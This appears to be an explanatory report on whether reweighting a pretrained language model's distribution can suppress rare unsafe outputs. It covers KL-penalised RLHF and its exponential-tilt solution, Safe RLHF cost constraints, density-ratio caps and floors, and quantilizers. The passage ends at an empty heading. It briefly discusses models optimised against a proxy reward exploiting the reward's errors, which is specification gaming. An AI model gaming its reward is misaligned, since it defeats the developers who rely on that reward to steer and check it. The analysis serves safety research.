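# Can reweighting a pretrained distribution suppress rare unsafe outputs?

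## Base models, unsafe outputs and reweighting

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution. It assigns a probability to every possible output, and using the model means drawing an output at random according to those probabilities. Much of what developers do to make a model safe amounts to reweighting, which means changing the probabilities so that outputs they regard as dangerous become less likely while the rest stay roughly as likely as before. The hard cases are dangerous outputs that were already rare, because a system that answers billions of requests will sooner or later produce even those.

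The same description fits image generators, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Some of the evidence on reweighting comes from GANs, but text is easier to start with because a language model's probabilities can be written down exactly.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that in many systems correspond to about three-quarters of an English word. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe such a model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over the next one. The network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

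P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With a vocabulary of two tokens and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step, so an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01.

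A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the string gets longer. An ordinary reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, far below one in a million. The rarity of a single unsafe string is therefore weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves. That depends on the total probability of all unsafe strings, which can be significant if there are enough of them, even when each is very unlikely.

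The softmax also gives every token some probability at every step, because an exponential is never zero. Every string up to the maximum length therefore has some probability too, however absurd or harmful it is (ignoring numbers so small that the computer rounds them to zero). The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with probability above zero. For a fair die, the support is the numbers one to six, so seven is outside it. For a softmax language model with nothing added at sampling time, the support is every string the model could spell out.

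Developers usually train these models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning then adjusts the network's parameters further, for instance using examples of good answers or a second model that grades replies. Changing the parameters changes the scores, which changes the token probabilities and therefore the probability of every whole output. In this report, p denotes the base model's distribution and q the distribution after reweighting, so p(y) is the probability that the base model produces output y. Both distributions depend on the prompt, which the notation omits.

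### Unsafe outputs and the one-in-a-million example

Let U be the unsafe set, the outputs that a model must not produce. Formally this takes no more than a yes-or-no test on outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such a test, with successful instructions for making chlorine gas as one of their cases. The base rate ε is the probability that the base model produces some member of U:

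ε = p(U) = the sum of p(y) over all y in U

If a model can give two unsafe replies to a prompt, with probabilities 0.002 and 0.001, its base rate on that prompt is 0.003. Base rates differ between prompts, often greatly, but a single rate is enough to explain the theory.

A sharp set U is an idealisation, because in practice a classifier, a human rater or a learned reward function decides what counts as unsafe, and each makes mistakes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a reward model is always a proxy for the preferences behind it, and that a language model optimised against the proxy can exploit its errors. It is still useful to assume a perfect test at first, because if reweighting has trouble suppressing rare unsafe outputs even then, a better classifier will not solve the problem.

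The examples from here on use a base rate of one unsafe output in a million. At that rate, a billion outputs contain about 1,000 unsafe ones, give or take about 30 if the draws are independent. The rate is a round number in the range that worries researchers, not a measurement of a particular product. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same figure in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* when they argue that even such a rare failure poses a large risk across billions of queries.

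If a model produces unsafe outputs with probability ε = 10⁻⁶, ordinary testing would almost certainly miss them. The probability of at least one unsafe output in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 0.1% for 1,000 draws, 63% for a million and almost 100% for a billion. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, so a developer could find nothing wrong in testing and release a model that produces its first unsafe output within days or hours.

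Volumes of a billion outputs are realistic, and the largest services far exceed them. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025, 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. In late June of that year, users on consumer plans sent 2.6 billion messages a day, or a billion roughly every nine hours. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) gives the company's audience as 1.2 billion weekly users. If they write at the same rate per head as users did in 2025, they send about 31 billion messages a week. At one reply per message, a base rate of one in a million would mean about 31,000 unsafe replies in that week. Image generation alone also exceeds a billion outputs a week. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* quotes an OpenAI product lead as saying that users create 1.5 billion images a week.

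Whether 1,000 unsafe outputs per billion is tolerable depends on what U contains. A thousand rude replies are a nuisance, but for harms as serious as a usable nerve agent recipe, even one may be too many. Cutting the rate by a factor of 1,000 would leave about one unsafe output per billion, or about 31 a week at 31 billion messages a week. It therefore matters whether reweighting makes an output rarer by some fixed factor or eliminates it.

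### Reweighting, and how far it moves a distribution

Reweighting a distribution means multiplying each output's probability by a weight, then dividing by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt allows only three outputs, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only C is unsafe. If A and B have a weight of 1 and C has a weight of 0.1, the products are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.01, which sum to 0.91. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.330 and 0.011.

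The density ratio q(y)/p(y) is the factor by which an output's probability has changed. The word "density" comes from continuous data such as images; for text it means probability. In the example the ratio is 1.10 for A and B and 0.11 for C. The ratios differ slightly from the weights because of the division by 0.91, which distributes the probability C loses between A and B in proportion to what they had.

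After training, any fine-tuned model q whose support lies inside that of the base model p can be described as a reweighting of p, with weight q(y)/p(y) on each output y. But training changes parameters that all outputs share, rather than setting each weight separately, so training against one reply may also lower the probability of similar replies or unintentionally raise the probability of others.

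A density ratio belongs to one output. To measure how far the distribution as a whole has moved, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over outputs drawn from q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the reweighting above, A and B together contribute 0.093 and C contributes −0.024, so KL(q‖p) is 0.069 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. KL(p‖q), which averages over p instead, is 0.136 nats. If C gets a weight of zero, KL(q‖p) is 0.105 nats but KL(p‖q) is infinite, because q assigns zero probability to an output that p can still produce. KL(q‖p) is infinite if q can produce something outside the support of p. Reweighting can't cause this, because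 any finite weight times zero is zero.

### Drawing samples from one distribution to get at another

A reweighted distribution over three outputs is easy to write down, but a language model has too many possible strings to list. The practical problem is therefore to sample from the reweighted distribution or estimate its properties. Two standard methods come up throughout the subject.

In rejection sampling, a program draws outputs from p and discards those that fail a test, repeating until one passes. If the test rejects C in the example, nine draws in ten pass, and the outputs that pass are A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. This is the safe-conditioned distribution, which is p restricted to the safe outputs and renormalised. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering a chatbot's replies in these terms, as the simplest way to imitate an aligned model without retraining the original.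 At a base rate of one unsafe output in a million, a program that discards unsafe outputs rarely has to draw again, but collecting them to study or train against takes about a million draws for each one.

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare output with fewer draws. The program draws from a proposal distribution r, which produces the outputs of interest more often, and corrects for this by counting each draw with the weight p(y)/r(y). If C has probability 0.1 under p and 0.5 under r, each C counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of an occurrence. In 100 draws, 50 Cs then count as 10 occurrences, giving the correct estimate of 0.1. In the standing example, a proposal that is unsafe half the time would yield about 500 unsafe outputs in 1,000 draws. Each would count on average as two millionths of an occurrence, giving an estimate of about one in a million.

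Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), do this with language models. Their proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the model under test, made by steering its internal activations. They report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would have about a 5% chance of including an unsafe output. On their benchmarks, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, a much smaller saving than the idealised arithmetic above might suggest.

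The method needs a suitable proposal r. If r never produces some kind of unsafe output that p does produce, the estimate omits that kind and is too low. If r produces it far too rarely, a few draws with enormous weights dominate the estimate. Zhao and colleagues state more generally that the quality of the estimates depends on how closely the proposal matches the distribution of interest. When that distribution is known only up to a constant factor, as is common, they also use a variant that divides every weight by the sum of the weights, which introduces some bias.

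### Reward training and the KL penalty

The most widely discussed way to deliberately change a language model's distribution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developer then fine-tunes the language model to earn a high reward r(y), a number assigned to each output y. Korbak and colleagues show that if training maximises only reward, the best possible q puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the runner-up is almost as good. This happens even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward function, because the objective doesn't reward variety. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model p, so that training maximises the average reward under q minus β · KL(q‖p). A large KL weight β keeps q close to p. A safety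 penalty can be added by deducting an amount λ from the reward of every unsafe output. The exact solution to this objective is a reweighting of p called the exponential tilt.

### Three separate questions

A training run may not find an exact solution even when one exists. Korbak and colleagues describe aligning a model as defining a distribution with the desired behaviour and then approximating it, and either step can fail without the other. Whether reweighting can suppress rare unsafe outputs is therefore three questions: whether the target distribution suppresses them, whether training approximates that target closely enough, and whether any limits placed on the density ratio still allow the suppression.

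A suitable target distribution would make unsafe outputs rare enough, or impossible, while roughly preserving the relative probabilities of safe outputs. Whether one exists is a mathematical question that doesn't involve a network or training data. In the example with A, B and C, giving C a weight of zero produces such a distribution. It is less obvious what a finite penalty does, or whether a softmax network can represent the target at all.

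A bound on the density ratio can require that no output become more than M times as likely as before (a cap) or less than m times as likely (a floor). Some of these bounds are safety guarantees, but a floor can also protect the outputs one wants to remove. In the same example, a floor of one half would forbid q from producing C less than 5% of the time.

In the most common training methods, the model learns from outputs it has produced itself. Zhao and colleagues observe that these methods directly reduce the probability of a bad output only if it appears among those outputs. If one output in a million is unsafe, a run that draws a million outputs will contain one unsafe output on average, and it has a 37% chance of containing none.

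## The distribution that a safety penalty aims at

Anyone can write down the ideal result of KL-penalised reward training without training a network. If every output y has a cost c(y) as well as a reward r(y), and each unit of cost takes λ off the reward, the best distribution q is the one that maximises

E_q[r(y) − λc(y)] − β · KL(q‖p)

where E_q denotes the average over outputs drawn from q. The solution is the exponential tilt:

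q(y) = p(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

### Deriving the exponential tilt

Write s(y) for the net score r(y) − λc(y). The KL divergence is itself an average over q, so the objective is a single average:

E_q[s(y) − β ln(q(y)/p(y))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of E_q[ln(q(y)/p(y)) − s(y)/β]. Since s(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(s(y)/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm:

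E_q[ln(q(y) / (p(y) · exp(s(y)/β)))]

Let Z be the sum of the terms p(y) · exp(s(y)/β), and let q\* be the distribution we get by dividing each term by Z. The expression then equals KL(q‖q\*) − ln Z. Since ln Z doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q equals q\* and positive otherwise, the tilt q\* is the only maximiser.

An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this derivation for any reward function. The derivation assumes that q can be any distribution, but a network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent the tilt exactly.

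### A yes/no penalty with equal rewards

In the simplest case every unsafe output costs 1, every safe output costs 0, and all outputs earn the same reward. The reward cancels when Z divides it out. Safe outputs get a weight of 1 and unsafe outputs a weight of exp(−λ/β), so the new unsafe rate is

q(U) = ε · exp(−λ/β) / (1 − ε + ε · exp(−λ/β))

The formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability of an unsafe output divided by the probability of a safe one:

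q(U)/(1 − q(U)) = exp(−λ/β) · ε/(1 − ε)

The penalty multiplies the odds by exp(−λ/β), whatever they were before. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, a weight of 0.1 on C corresponds to λ/β = 2.3. With λ/β = 10, the odds fall by a factor of about 22,000, whether the base model shows the behaviour half the time or once in a million draws. In the second case, the rate falls to about 4.5 in 10¹¹.

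| λ/β | Weight on unsafe outputs | Unsafe rate, from one in a million | Unsafe outputs among 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 31,000 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 11,400 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 209 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00006 |

If ChatGPT's weekly traffic is 31 billion, as estimated earlier, the last row amounts to one unsafe output in about 300 years. Under the formula, an output's rarity does not make it harder to suppress.

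The penalty also preserves the relative probabilities of safe outputs. All of them have the same weight, so if the base model produces one safe reply twice as often as another, the tilted model does too. *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (Lakshminarayanan, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for models that plan a machine's movements around obstacles. Its penalty is zero for every plan that satisfies the constraints and positive, by an amount that can vary, for every plan that breaks one. The paper shows that the tilt preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted plans at any strength. As the tilt gets stronger, the probability of a violation never rises and tends to zero. These results require only that the original model gives permitted plans some probability.

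### Removing the unsafe set completely

At any finite λ the weight on unsafe outputs is small but positive, so the tilt still has the same support as the base model. As λ goes to infinity the weight goes to zero, and the tilt becomes

q(y) = p(y)/(1 − ε) for safe outputs, and 0 for unsafe ones

A safety penalty is meant to produce the pretrained distribution conditioned on the output being safe, which is also the distribution that rejection sampling produces. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse but can otherwise behave normally.

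Among all distributions that never produce an unsafe output, the safe-conditioned distribution is the closest to the base model in KL divergence. To see why, call it p_S and take any other fully safe distribution q. On the safe set, p_S(y)/p(y) is the constant 1/(1 − ε), so the logarithm of q(y)/p(y) splits into ln(q(y)/p_S(y)) plus that constant's logarithm. Averaging over q gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) − ln(1 − ε)

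The first term is zero only when q equals p_S, so the remaining −ln(1 − ε) is the smallest KL divergence from p that a completely safe q can have. It is 0.69 nats when half of p's outputs are unsafe, 0.105 nats when one in ten are, and about a millionth of a nat when one in a million are. In this sense, removing unsafe outputs requires the least change to p when they are rare. In the one-in-a-million case, the safe outputs absorb only a millionth of the total probability, which makes each of them 1.000001 times as likely as before. The unsafe outputs don't enter the sum, because KL(q‖p) averages over q and q never produces them.

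A finite penalty does not reduce the probability of the unsafe set to exactly zero. As that probability approaches zero, the KL saved per unit of probability restored grows without bound, so it eventually outweighs any finite λ. At λ/β = 10, the remaining probability hardly matters in practice. Whether fine-tuning can reach exactly zero at all is discussed later.

The possible improvement in the objective is also tiny. With equal rewards of zero and λ/β = 10, the unchanged base model scores −10⁻⁵β, and the best possible distribution scores about −10⁻⁶β. A run that did nothing to suppress unsafe outputs would therefore score only about nine millionths of β below the optimum.

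### When unsafe outputs earn a higher reward

Equal rewards are a generous assumption. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer scores higher than a refusal on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness, so a reward model trained on helpfulness will tend to favour the dangerous answer.

Suppose every unsafe output earns g more reward than every safe one. The odds of an unsafe output are then multiplied by

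exp((g − λ)/β)

A penalty pushes the rate of unsafe outputs below the base rate only if it exceeds the reward gap. Suppose β = 0.1, the gap is 2, and the base rate is again one in a million. With no penalty, the ideal solution produces unsafe outputs 99.8% of the time. A penalty of λ = 1 lowers this to 2.2%, which is still 22,000 times the base rate, even though the same ratio λ/β = 10 suppressed unsafe outputs well when rewards were equal. At λ = 2 the rate returns to one in a million, and at λ = 3 it falls to 4.5 in 10¹¹.

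In practice, rewards differ within the unsafe set, so the formula uses the average of exp(r(y)/β) over unsafe outputs. Because this is an average of exponentials, a few outputs with very high rewards can dominate it, even if they make up a small fraction of the unsafe set. A developer who sets λ by the typical reward gap may therefore set it too low. An infinite penalty avoids this problem because no finite reward can outweigh it.

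In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out that a developer can tilt for reward and safety in separate steps, in either order, and reach the same distribution. This works because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If safety comes second, that step starts from the reward-trained model's rate of unsafe outputs. In the example above, that rate would be 99.8%, so unsafe outputs would no longer be rare.

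### Graded costs

In practice, the cost is usually a score from a learned model rather than a yes/no label. With λ/β = 10, an output of cost 1 becomes 22,000 times less likely relative to an output of cost 0, but one of cost 0.1 becomes only 2.7 times less likely. If half of the unsafe probability sits at each of these costs, the total unsafe rate falls about fivefold, from one in a million to 1.8 in ten million. The rate still tends to zero, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' result says, but unsafe outputs with low costs can make it fall far more slowly than the yes/no formula suggests.

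Costs may also vary among safe outputs. Dai and colleagues train their cost model to score harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. A refusal might then score −3 and a careful, useful answer −2. Both are safe, but at λ/β = 10 the tilt multiplies the odds of the refusal relative to the answer by 22,000. This may partly explain why large fixed penalties did badly in their experiments. They tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness.

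Errors in the cost limit how much any penalty can suppress unsafe outputs. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test replies as safe or unsafe, and in the next two rounds about 85%. Suppose such a model gave one unsafe output in seven the same cost as a safe one. Even an infinite λ would then reduce the total unsafe rate only sevenfold, from one in a million to about 1.4 in ten million. Cost models also misclassify safe replies as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) traces some of these errors to training on comparisons. A cost model trained this way can give a safe reply a positive score because it is slightly more harmful than another safe reply. The paper's own cost model learns from absolute safety labels instead.

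### Limits on average cost

A developer can set a limit on cost and let an algorithm find the λ that meets it, instead of choosing λ by hand. Safe RLHF works this way. Dai and colleagues start with the goal of maximising reward while keeping the cost of every output at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible replies, they limit the average cost over prompts and replies instead. The limit was 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

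The algorithm alternates between updating the model to increase reward minus λ times cost and updating λ, which it raises if the recent average cost is above the limit and lowers if the average is below. λ is now a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost at which the constraint is just satisfied. Dai and colleagues write the objective without a KL term and add one during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) combines the objective and the KL term in a single formula.

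Wachi and colleagues prove that the best distribution under such a limit is again an exponential tilt, provided that some model stays strictly below the limit. Their multiplier is zero whenever the solution without a safety term already meets the limit. With equal rewards, that solution is the base model. If the limit allows one unsafe output in a thousand and the base model produces one in a million, the constraint does not suppress unsafe outputs.

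Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, look for the distribution closest to the base model among those whose average bias score is below a threshold. If the base model's average score is already below the threshold, that distribution is the base model itself.

When reward does favour unsafe outputs, an average limit can let them become more common. In the same example, reward training could raise the unsafe rate from one in a million to one in a thousand before λ had to rise above zero. The limit forces a reduction only if it is below the existing rate. With a yes/no cost and equal rewards, a limit of one in a billion would give λ/β = 6.9.

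Negative costs loosen the constraint further, because very safe replies can offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is −3 and safe replies average −4. If one output in a million is unsafe, the unsafe outputs would need an average cost of about a million to break the limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two replies with costs of −10 and +5 satisfy an average limit of zero, although the second is unsafe.

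Peng and colleagues also tested the average constraint on a model whose average cost was already below zero but which gave unsafe replies to nearly half of the prompts. Further training under the constraint didn't improve its safety. Dai and colleagues report something similar from their third round of Safe RLHF, when the model was already fairly safe and training tended to maintain harmlessness rather than increase it. Safe RLHF had by then reduced common harms considerably. Over the three rounds, which also added prompts from deliberate attempts to break the model, the share of harmful replies on their evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, which is still about 24,500 times a rate of one in a million.

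Peng and colleagues propose replacing the cost c with max(c, 0), so that safe replies count as zero however safe they are. The average of max(c, 0) is zero only if every reply has a cost of zero or less, so a limit of zero on the average constrains every output. Under the usual cost-model test, the published Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, had an average cost of −12.5 but still gave unsafe replies 9.4% of the time. Peng and colleagues' method reduced this rate to 3.9%. GPT-4, judging replies to a largely different set of prompts, rated 51% of the Safe RLHF model's replies as safe, compared with 72% for Peng and colleagues' model. The change helps with common failures, but these tests are much too coarse to show its effect on rare ones.

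A finite multiplier also can't enforce a limit that applies to every output. Wachi and colleagues require that some model satisfy the limit with room to spare, but no model can have an average of max(c, 0) below zero, and the tilt satisfies the limit only as λ goes to infinity. Peng and colleagues let λ rise during training and never let it fall, but they cap it to keep the process under control. At the cap, the ideal solution is a strong tilt that still gives unsafe outputs some probability.

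The ceiling in Safe RLHF is less obvious. Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, then divide the combined loss by 1 + λ. If we ignore an extra term that ties the model to its instruction data, we can derive that the cost has a coefficient of 2λ/(β(1 + λ)) in the tilt's exponent. However large λ grows, this stays below 2/β, which is 20 at their setting of β = 0.1. An output of cost 1 could therefore become at most 485 million times less likely relative to one of cost 0. That would be enough for most purposes, but the resulting distribution still isn't the safe-conditioned one.

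Several later methods strengthen the guarantee but do not necessarily change what it covers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its average limit, and adds a statistical guarantee that it does. But if the limit is slack, certifying that the model meets it reveals little about rare outputs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier λ with a fixed penalty, partly because adjusting λ ensures safety only on average across training steps. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists other alternatives, including a constraint on the whole distribution of costs and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training.

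### KL-penalised training as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The base model p is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the tilt is the posterior. For the yes/no penalty, the tilt is the distribution of base-model outputs that pass a test, where every safe output passes and an unsafe output passes with probability exp(−λ/β). At λ/β = 10, an unsafe output passes about once in 22,000 attempts, and with an infinite penalty it never passes. In principle, rejection sampling with this test would draw from the tilt.

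The proof is undisputed. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it and notes that it is the same as the standard justification for variational inference, a family of methods that approximate a posterior by minimising a KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues add the argument that the KL penalty belongs in the objective because it turns reward maximisation into updating a generative model.

It is less certain how well this picture describes real training. Korbak and colleagues concede that it doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) favours the Bayesian reading, but says that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run at a chosen KL divergence. A run that stops early may not have reached the posterior. Shen and colleagues add that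 sampling exactly from such a tilted distribution is generally intractable for a language model.

More fundamentally, some alignment researchers object that staying close to the base model is a workaround for a poor reward. They see no special reason to imitate web text, and they think developers who want variety should reward it. In their view, developers would ideally describe what they want accurately and optimise for it. The KL penalty would still help to maintain exploration and stop the model from changing faster than the reward model can keep up. Defenders of the Bayesian reading reply that feedback on hard questions, such as whether an answer is true, may never be good enough to optimise without restraint. They also argue that a conditioned version of the base distribution is exactly the right target if the goal is a good predictor.

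For rare unsafe outputs, the disagreement depends on how far one trusts the reward. Suppose unsafe outputs earn 2 more than safe ones before the penalty, and the penalty is 2.1, so the final reward slightly favors safe outputs. With β = 0.1, the unsafe rate falls from one in a million to about 0.37 in a million, and with β = 0.01 it falls to 4.5 in 10¹¹. If the penalty is 1.9 instead, the rate rises to 2.7 in a million with β = 0.1 and to 2.2% with β = 0.01. Lowering β loosens the tie to the base model, which greatly reduces the unsafe rate when the reward ranks safe outputs first but greatly increases it when the reward ranks unsafe outputs first.

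## Upper and lower bounds on the density ratio

A developer who does not fully trust the reward can limit how much training changes the probability of any output. A cap M requires q(y) ≤ M · p(y) for every output y, and a floor m requires q(y) ≥ m · p(y). Both limits also apply to the total probability of the unsafe outputs.

### What a cap and a floor imply

Summing the cap over all unsafe outputs gives

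q(U) = Σ q(y) ≤ M · Σ p(y) = Mε

and summing the floor gives

q(U) = Σ q(y) ≥ m · Σ p(y) = mε

With a base rate of one in a million, a cap of 10 keeps the unsafe rate at or below one in 100,000, and a floor of one half keeps it at or above one in two million.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use the cap result to limit copying. They measure the cap in bits, so k bits means M = 2ᵏ, and they compare the model with one that never had access to the copyrighted work. The comparison model would usually reproduce a long passage from the work only by accident. If it did so with probability 10⁻³⁰, a cap of a million (about 20 bits) would limit the capped model's probability of copying the passage to at most 10⁻²⁴.

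The proof uses no information about U, so a cap covers every set of outputs, including harms that nobody has listed or trained a classifier to recognise. But a cap doesn't guarantee fewer unsafe outputs, because the unchanged base model satisfies every cap of 1 or more. At 31 billion replies a week, all 31,000 unsafe ones could remain, and a cap of 10 would allow up to 310,000.

A cap on the density ratio also allows unsafe outputs to be removed completely, provided it is at least 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the pretrained probability of an unsafe output. This is the ratio that the safe-conditioned distribution has on every safe output. It is barely above 1 when one output in a million is unsafe and 2 when half of them are. Under a smaller cap, the total probability of the safe outputs would be less than 1, so some probability would remain on unsafe ones.

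A floor makes it impossible to remove unsafe replies completely. If the floor m is one half, at least 15,500 of the 31,000 weekly unsafe replies remain, whatever the reward or the training method. Developers might still want a floor because it stops training from eliminating unusual but harmless outputs. They could apply it only to safe outputs, but then they would need a reliable test for safety, which a cap does not require.

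| Limit on the density ratio | Lowest unsafe rate allowed | Highest unsafe rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Floor of one half | 1 in 2 million | about 50% |
| Both | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 |

(The table assumes a base rate of one in a million. The 50% arises because the floor also reserves half of the safe outputs' original probability.)

Some well-known guarantees have both an upper and a lower limit. Differential privacy, a standard criterion for protecting personal data, limits how much one record can raise or lower the probability of each model that training might produce. Vyas and colleagues point out several differences between differential privacy and their own criterion, which limits outputs rather than models. Their criterion also has no lower limit. A safety method that applied two-sided limits to outputs would restrict how far it could reduce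 the probability of unsafe ones.

How much the cap helps depends on the reference model's own unsafe rate. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) considers a developer who has several models, only some of which are safe. If a system that combines them gives each output at most M times the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, the system's unsafe rate is at most M times that of the safest model. The developer doesn't need to know which model that is. If the models agree on too little for these capped probabilities to sum to one, the system can abstain with the remaining probability.

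### The floor under any finite penalty

KL-penalised training doesn't impose a cap or a floor explicitly, but its ideal solution has both whenever the score is bounded. Suppose the net score s(y), which combines reward and penalty, lies between a minimum and a maximum that differ by R. The density ratio of the exponential tilt is exp(s(y)/β)/Z. Z is the average of exp(s(y)/β) under the base model, as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) write in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, so it must lie between the smallest and largest values of that exponential. Dividing by Z therefore gives

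exp(−R/β) ≤ q(y)/p(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

With equal rewards, a penalty of 1 on unsafe outputs and β = 0.1, R/β is 10 and the density ratio lies between 1/22,000 and 22,000. The ratio for rare unsafe outputs is almost exactly at the lower bound. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 2 and a penalty of 1, it was close to the upper bound.

Any finite penalty therefore creates a floor, but often one too low to matter. If the score range R is 10 and β is 0.1, the floor is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and the cap is about 3 × 10⁴³. This cap offers no protection, because any cap above 1/ε allows an unsafe rate of 100%. At a base rate ε of one in a million, the cap is informative only if R/β is below 13.8. To get a useful cap, a developer must narrow the range of scores, raise β or choose a method that limits the ratio directly.

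### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer in a paper presented in 2016. A quantilizer ranks outputs by reward and draws at random from the best fraction α of the base distribution. The density ratio is 1/α for outputs inside that fraction, zero for outputs outside it, and between the two for an output that straddles the boundary. The ratio therefore never exceeds 1/α, but it has no positive lower bound.

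In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only C is unsafe. Suppose the reward mistakenly ranks C first, then B, then A. With α = 0.2, the top-ranked fifth of the base probability consists of all of C's and a third of B's. The quantilizer then produces C half the time, five times as often as the base model, and never produces A. If the reward ranked C last, α = 0.9 would give exactly the safe-conditioned distribution.

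Taylor's guarantee concerns harms that the reward leaves out. Let c(y) be a hidden cost that is never negative. Since q(y) is at most p(y)/α,

E_q[c(y)] ≤ E_p[c(y)]/α

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, states that the expected cost of drawing from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of drawing from the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times. If unsafe outputs have cost 1 and safe ones have cost 0, the expected cost is the probability of an unsafe output, so this is the same as the cap result.

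Taylor also proved that no other distribution offers a better trade-off between reward and worst-case hidden cost. Carey (2019) gives a proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that takes any distribution q and finds its highest density ratio, M, relative to the base model p. Suppose we know only that the hidden cost averages at most k under p. In the worst case, all of the cost falls on the output with ratio M, and the average cost under q is Mk, so the worst case depends only on M. Among all distributions whose density ratio never exceeds M, the quantilizer with α = 1/M earns the most reward, because it gives the best outputs as much probability as that cap permits. If q can produce an output that p cannot, its worst-case cost is unlimited, because the bound on average cost under p does not limit the cost of outputs that p never produces.

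The result is most useful to a developer who has a trustworthy base model but knows almost nothing about what could go wrong. It is less useful for suppressing a known class of rare outputs. The quantilizer removes these outputs completely if the reward ranks them low enough to be discarded, but if it ranks them first, their rate rises to ε/α. With α = 0.01, a rate of one in a million becomes one in 10,000, or 3.1 million unsafe replies a week at the traffic assumed above.

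The guarantee also fails if the hidden cost can be arbitrarily negative, meaning that some outputs are far better than the reward indicates. Large hidden benefits can then offset severe harms in the base model's average, much as very safe replies offset unsafe ones under an average cost limit. Carey proves that if hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base model has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are unlimited but the harm from any one output is limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain maximisation.

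#### Objections to quantilizers

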